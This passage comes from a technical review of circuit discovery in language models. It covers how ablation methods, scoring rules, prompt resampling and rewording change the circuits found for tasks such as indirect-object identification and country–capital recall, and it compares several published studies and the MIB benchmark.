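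The circuit scores above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. A score below 0% means it favours the wrong name. The original hypothesis was about particular edges at particular positions, and the test that matches it most closely gave a median well above 100%. On that test, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it probably leaves out parts of the model that weaken this preference.

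A tiny transformer compiled from a known program helps to explain why no single score is the true one. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with one from another text of the same length therefore changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so by that test the edge is essential. Miller and colleagues found that three automatic search methods recovered the "correct" circuit perfectly once the definition of correct used the same kind of ablation as the search.

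For capitals too, the ablation method changes the circuit's task, even though the prompts are identical. If the rest of the model carries values from the Brasilia prompt, the circuit only has to choose the right country. With zero ablation, it would also have to supply the information that a country should come next.

The closest evidence on factual recall is from the circuit for athletes' sports, which Miller and colleagues also tested and found similarly sensitive. The sentiment and capital-city results are also hard to compare because they come from different tests. The capital-city scores come from corrupting edges at every position, whereas the test of the nine sentiment heads replaced head outputs at the adjective and verb.

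### Good on average, poor on single prompts

The result also depends on whether the averaging or the division comes first. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

Miller and colleagues likewise got much higher scores on IOI when they divided before averaging. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The researchers worry that a circuit can look faithful on average because very high and very low scores cancel out.

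Wu and colleagues consider the most extreme scores largely harmless. In one subject–verb example, the circuit's error relative to the full model's effect was 0.27 with 31 edges but about 80 in a larger circuit. Such scores tend to occur where the full model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model is usually smaller on these prompts than on others. Even apart from these outliers, scores vary so much between prompts that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

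Capital pairs should produce fewer of these outliers. Their clean and corrupted scores differ by 12.84 logits on average, and the difference should be far from zero whenever GPT-2 predicts both capitals correctly. Film reviews are more likely to produce outliers, because GPT-2 may score "great" barely above "terrible" after a lukewarm review.

### Searching again with other prompts

A circuit may also change when researchers repeat the search with a different set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset by drawing prompts from the old one with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They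 built 100 datasets this way and compared the resulting circuits.

The average IoU between two circuits was 0.561. If both had 300 edges, they would share about 216. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Approximation causes only part of the instability. Even when measured exactly, the effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often around half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search averages these scores and then applies a cut-off, so a small change in the average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

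Changes to the method had even larger effects in some cases. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the search on IOI produced circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared only one edge (an IoU of 0.071). But all the IOI circuits in that comparison were small, with 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were so unfaithful, their disagreement is weak evidence that faithful circuits would also change with the method. The capital-city circuits, for example, had several hundred edges and scores around 90%.

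The bootstrap result nevertheless affects how to interpret the edge IoU of about 0.4 between the circuits for the two capital-city tasks. If two searches on the same task typically reached only 0.56, we could not expect much more than 0.4 from two different tasks. The comparison is rough, since the 0.56 comes from other tasks and mostly from other models. Researchers could run a bootstrap on the 190 capital-city examples without writing new prompts. Each resample would contain about 120 distinct examples.

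Wu and colleagues tried to make the search itself more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in an edge's value, which assumes that the value changes at a steady rate as the prompts blend into each other. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the edge's value at step k and gₖ is the gradient there. In the invented Rome example, the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of z until z reaches 2, then stays flat. Suppose z passes through 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 as the prompt changes from Paris to Rome. The gradients at the start of the four steps are 3, 0, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies their average, 0.75, by 4 and gets 3. CEAP gets 3 × 2 = 6, which is the true effect.

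The circuits CEAP found on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. CEAP's circuits still differed between samples.

### Does rewording change the circuit?

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, written to several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on the prompt where it was found encouraged singular verbs when patched on another prompt.

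Méloux and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. When they paraphrased the prompts, the average IoU was 0.799, well above the 0.561 for bootstrap samples. The paraphrase average leaves out the subject–verb task, whose prompts they did not paraphrase. The designs also differ, and a search that averages over many wordings can return a similar mixture of circuits each time, even if each wording uses its own.

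If wording matters as much for capitals, prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" and "The capital of Albania is Tirana, and Tirana is the capital of" could give different circuits for the same fact. Rewording barely changed the linear map from countries to capitals in GPT-J, but the circuit could still differ. The map summarises the relation between an early vector and the output, and different edges could produce the same relation.

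### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their edges

So far, the different circuits have been by-products of searches that looked for one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits on purpose. Their method gives every edge in GPT-2 small an adjustable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the edge is switched on. Training rewards circuits that are accurate and small, and whose removal damages the model. After finding one circuit R, the researchers search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

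penalty = (1/|E|) Σₑ∈R σ(lₑ)

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. On IOI, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name in 100% of cases. The two shared 96 edges, for an IoU of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal operation. They also argue mathematically that this should be expected. A model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, and there are so many possible subsets of edges that different subsets will have nearly the same sum. The sums don't have to match exactly, because if the right answer leads by 6 logits, a circuit can change each logit by almost 3 and still give the same answer. GPT-2's average lead on Capital-Country is 6.12 logits, so circuits for that task have similar room to differ.

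There is strong evidence that many sets of edges are sufficient, but weaker evidence that each is a separate mechanism. One reason is that when the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289, so if the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect it to keep working. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or other edges may interfere with the second circuit unless they are also removed.

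The circuits from repeated searches also had more structure in common than their small overlap suggests. They averaged 929 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits despite the penalty. One would expect none by chance. A circuit with only those 11 edges was more than 90% accurate.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which run from the token embeddings to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

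Head 10.7 probably produces the right name in the three-edge circuit in a way that GPT-2 normally doesn't. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, it is one of the heads that lower the scores of names they attend to. Its query and key inputs are zero in the three-edge circuit, so it should attend equally to all earlier positions. In an IOI sentence, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once. A head that suppresses every name it attends to would therefore suppress the wrong one about twice as much, leaving the right name with the higher score. This explanation is untested, but it would account for how a head that normally lowers the right answer's score can produce that answer almost alone.

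The researchers also tested whether the three edges were necessary. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it. The drop after removing two must therefore involve other routes.

When the researchers banned all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. They did find accurate circuits after splitting the prompts by the order of the names, but this split makes the task much easier. In prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and in prompts with the opposite order it is always the second. A circuit can then succeed by position alone, without identifying the repeated name.

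On the Tirana prompt, identifying the continent would be a similar shortcut.

### How much comes from setting edges to zero?

Most of the circuits in this study had to work with the rest of the model set to zero. As the three-edge chain suggests, this can reward computations that depend on the model being in an unnatural state. Chen and colleagues also ran three other search methods on IOI. One of them, EAP, returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. The other two help to separate the effect of zero ablation from that of the scoring rule. ACDC can remove edges in different orders, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep from different random starting points:

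| Search | Rest of the model | Average edges | In every circuit | In at least one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching all next-word probabilities | Corrupted values | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the task alone | Corrupted values | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

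When ACDC replaced activations with corrupted values, about half of the edges in a typical circuit appeared in every run, compared with only about a seventh when it used zeros. The circuits found with zeros were also six times as large. Zero ablation thus accounts for much of the disagreement between ACDC circuits.

The Edge Pruning results show that it can't be the only cause. Changing the scoring rule, while using corrupted values throughout, cut the number of edges common to all circuits from 226 to 35. Many more circuits can give the right name than can reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

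None of these experiments used capitals or sentiment. The capital-city circuits were found using corrupted values, which favours stability, but many of the searches scored edges using only the right country and one wrong one. A score based on all possible next words, as in Khadka's study, should leave fewer alternative circuits.

### Different edges, same computation?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found many circuits for one task but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. They ran ACDC on three samples of each in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

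Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, since in Pythia-1.4b the average IoU was only 0.385 even within a frequency band, compared with 0.366 between bands. There were some signs of specialisation, as circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

To test for specialisation, the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the added edges' own condition, whereas specialised edges should help mainly with words from their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

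Makou and colleagues also checked that their procedure could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, disabling attention or MLPs confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing.

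Another of their tests is less persuasive. They replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with that of a prompt from another frequency band, and the four larger models each gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the stream largely contains the answer, so the swap would work even if the model had found the two answers in different ways.

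The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues mainly showed that different sets of edges are sufficient, and didn't compare the steps those sets carry out. Makou and colleagues showed that when circuits differ because of a change in word frequency, which is a common cause, their computations need not differ. They explicitly leave open whether the model contains several independent pathways. A model could have one main procedure with many interchangeable connections, and a search that penalised reusing connections would then find many circuits for it.

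In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues also found that the heads performing a role could change while the overall algorithm remained similar. They followed circuits for tasks such as IOI through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, and compared models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared heads and their roles, which is coarser than matching edges and would miss some differences.

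It is uncertain how well this applies to capitals. In copying and IOI, the answer is in the prompt, whereas "Albania" has to come from the model's weights. The model could use different neurons for rare and common countries but the same edges between whole MLPs, and none of these edge comparisons would detect that.

### When a test keeps too many edges

Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For example, if a circuit contains a single edge from MLP 0 to a later head, MLP 0's normal output reaches the whole model under source-level evaluation.

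In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. Keeping all outgoing edges from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The shared edges are an incomplete core, so these figures don't mean that a typical published score is 85 points too high.

Hanna and colleagues corrupt every edge outside the circuit, so the main capital-city scores are not inflated in this way. Claims about whole heads are more likely to be affected. The nine sentiment heads, for instance, may send their outputs to many components that play no part in the proposed explanation.

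Edge-level tests still don't distinguish between token positions, so two circuits could use the same edge at different positions and each would appear to work on the other's prompts. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for copying, and it applies equally to capitals.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit where the model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. The researchers used EAP-IG to keep the top 5% of edges for each task and for an equal mixture of the two:

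| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture did well on both. It mostly combined the other two. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A high score on the mixture therefore did not reveal that the prompts required different mechanisms.

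A circuit found on one variant of a task may also not work on another. The researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI with two or three people, across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Those 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

Capital-city prompts could well contain such a mixture. "Mexico City, the capital of" contains the answer, and "Tunis" shares its beginning with "Tunisia", so GPT-2 may use copying or spelling for these. "Tirana" has no such overlap with "Albania". A search over all 190 prompts averages the edge scores, so the resulting circuit could combine a copying route with a recall route. One could check this by finding a circuit of the same size for each kind of name and testing each circuit on the other kind.

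A set of film reviews may also mix different kinds of cases. The model can get the sentiment of "incredible" from one word, but it has to combine two words for "not bad". The average effect of erasing sentiment at commas could hide a minority of reviews where the model relies heavily on the commas.

One could also group prompts by their edge scores. The researchers computed scores for each prompt, reduced them to 20 dimensions and clustered the prompts. The clusters separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, they also separated the variants in most of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but for other pairs, circuits found from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Clustering capital-city prompts might therefore reveal a sharp division between copying and recall, but would probably miss a subtle one.

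### What the standard benchmark tests

A shared benchmark could make such comparisons routine. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, has one part for circuits and another for locating particular variables inside a model. The circuit part uses IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, but no sentiment or country–capital tasks.

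The part on variables comes closer, because it includes facts from the RAVEL dataset about a city's country, continent and language. A method has to change one of these without changing the others, for example by making the model place Paris in another country but still give its language as French. This tests whether facts about a city are separable, much like the swaps between China and Nigeria, but not which edges the model uses to get from a capital to its country.

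In most of MIB's circuit tasks, the prompt contains the answer or the numbers needed to compute it, so the benchmark's ranking of search methods depends little on tasks that require recalling a stored association. That ranking may not hold for capitals, where replacing EAP with EAP-IG made far more difference than on any other task tested in the same comparison. It may also not hold for copying. Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, but in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy on copying, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.
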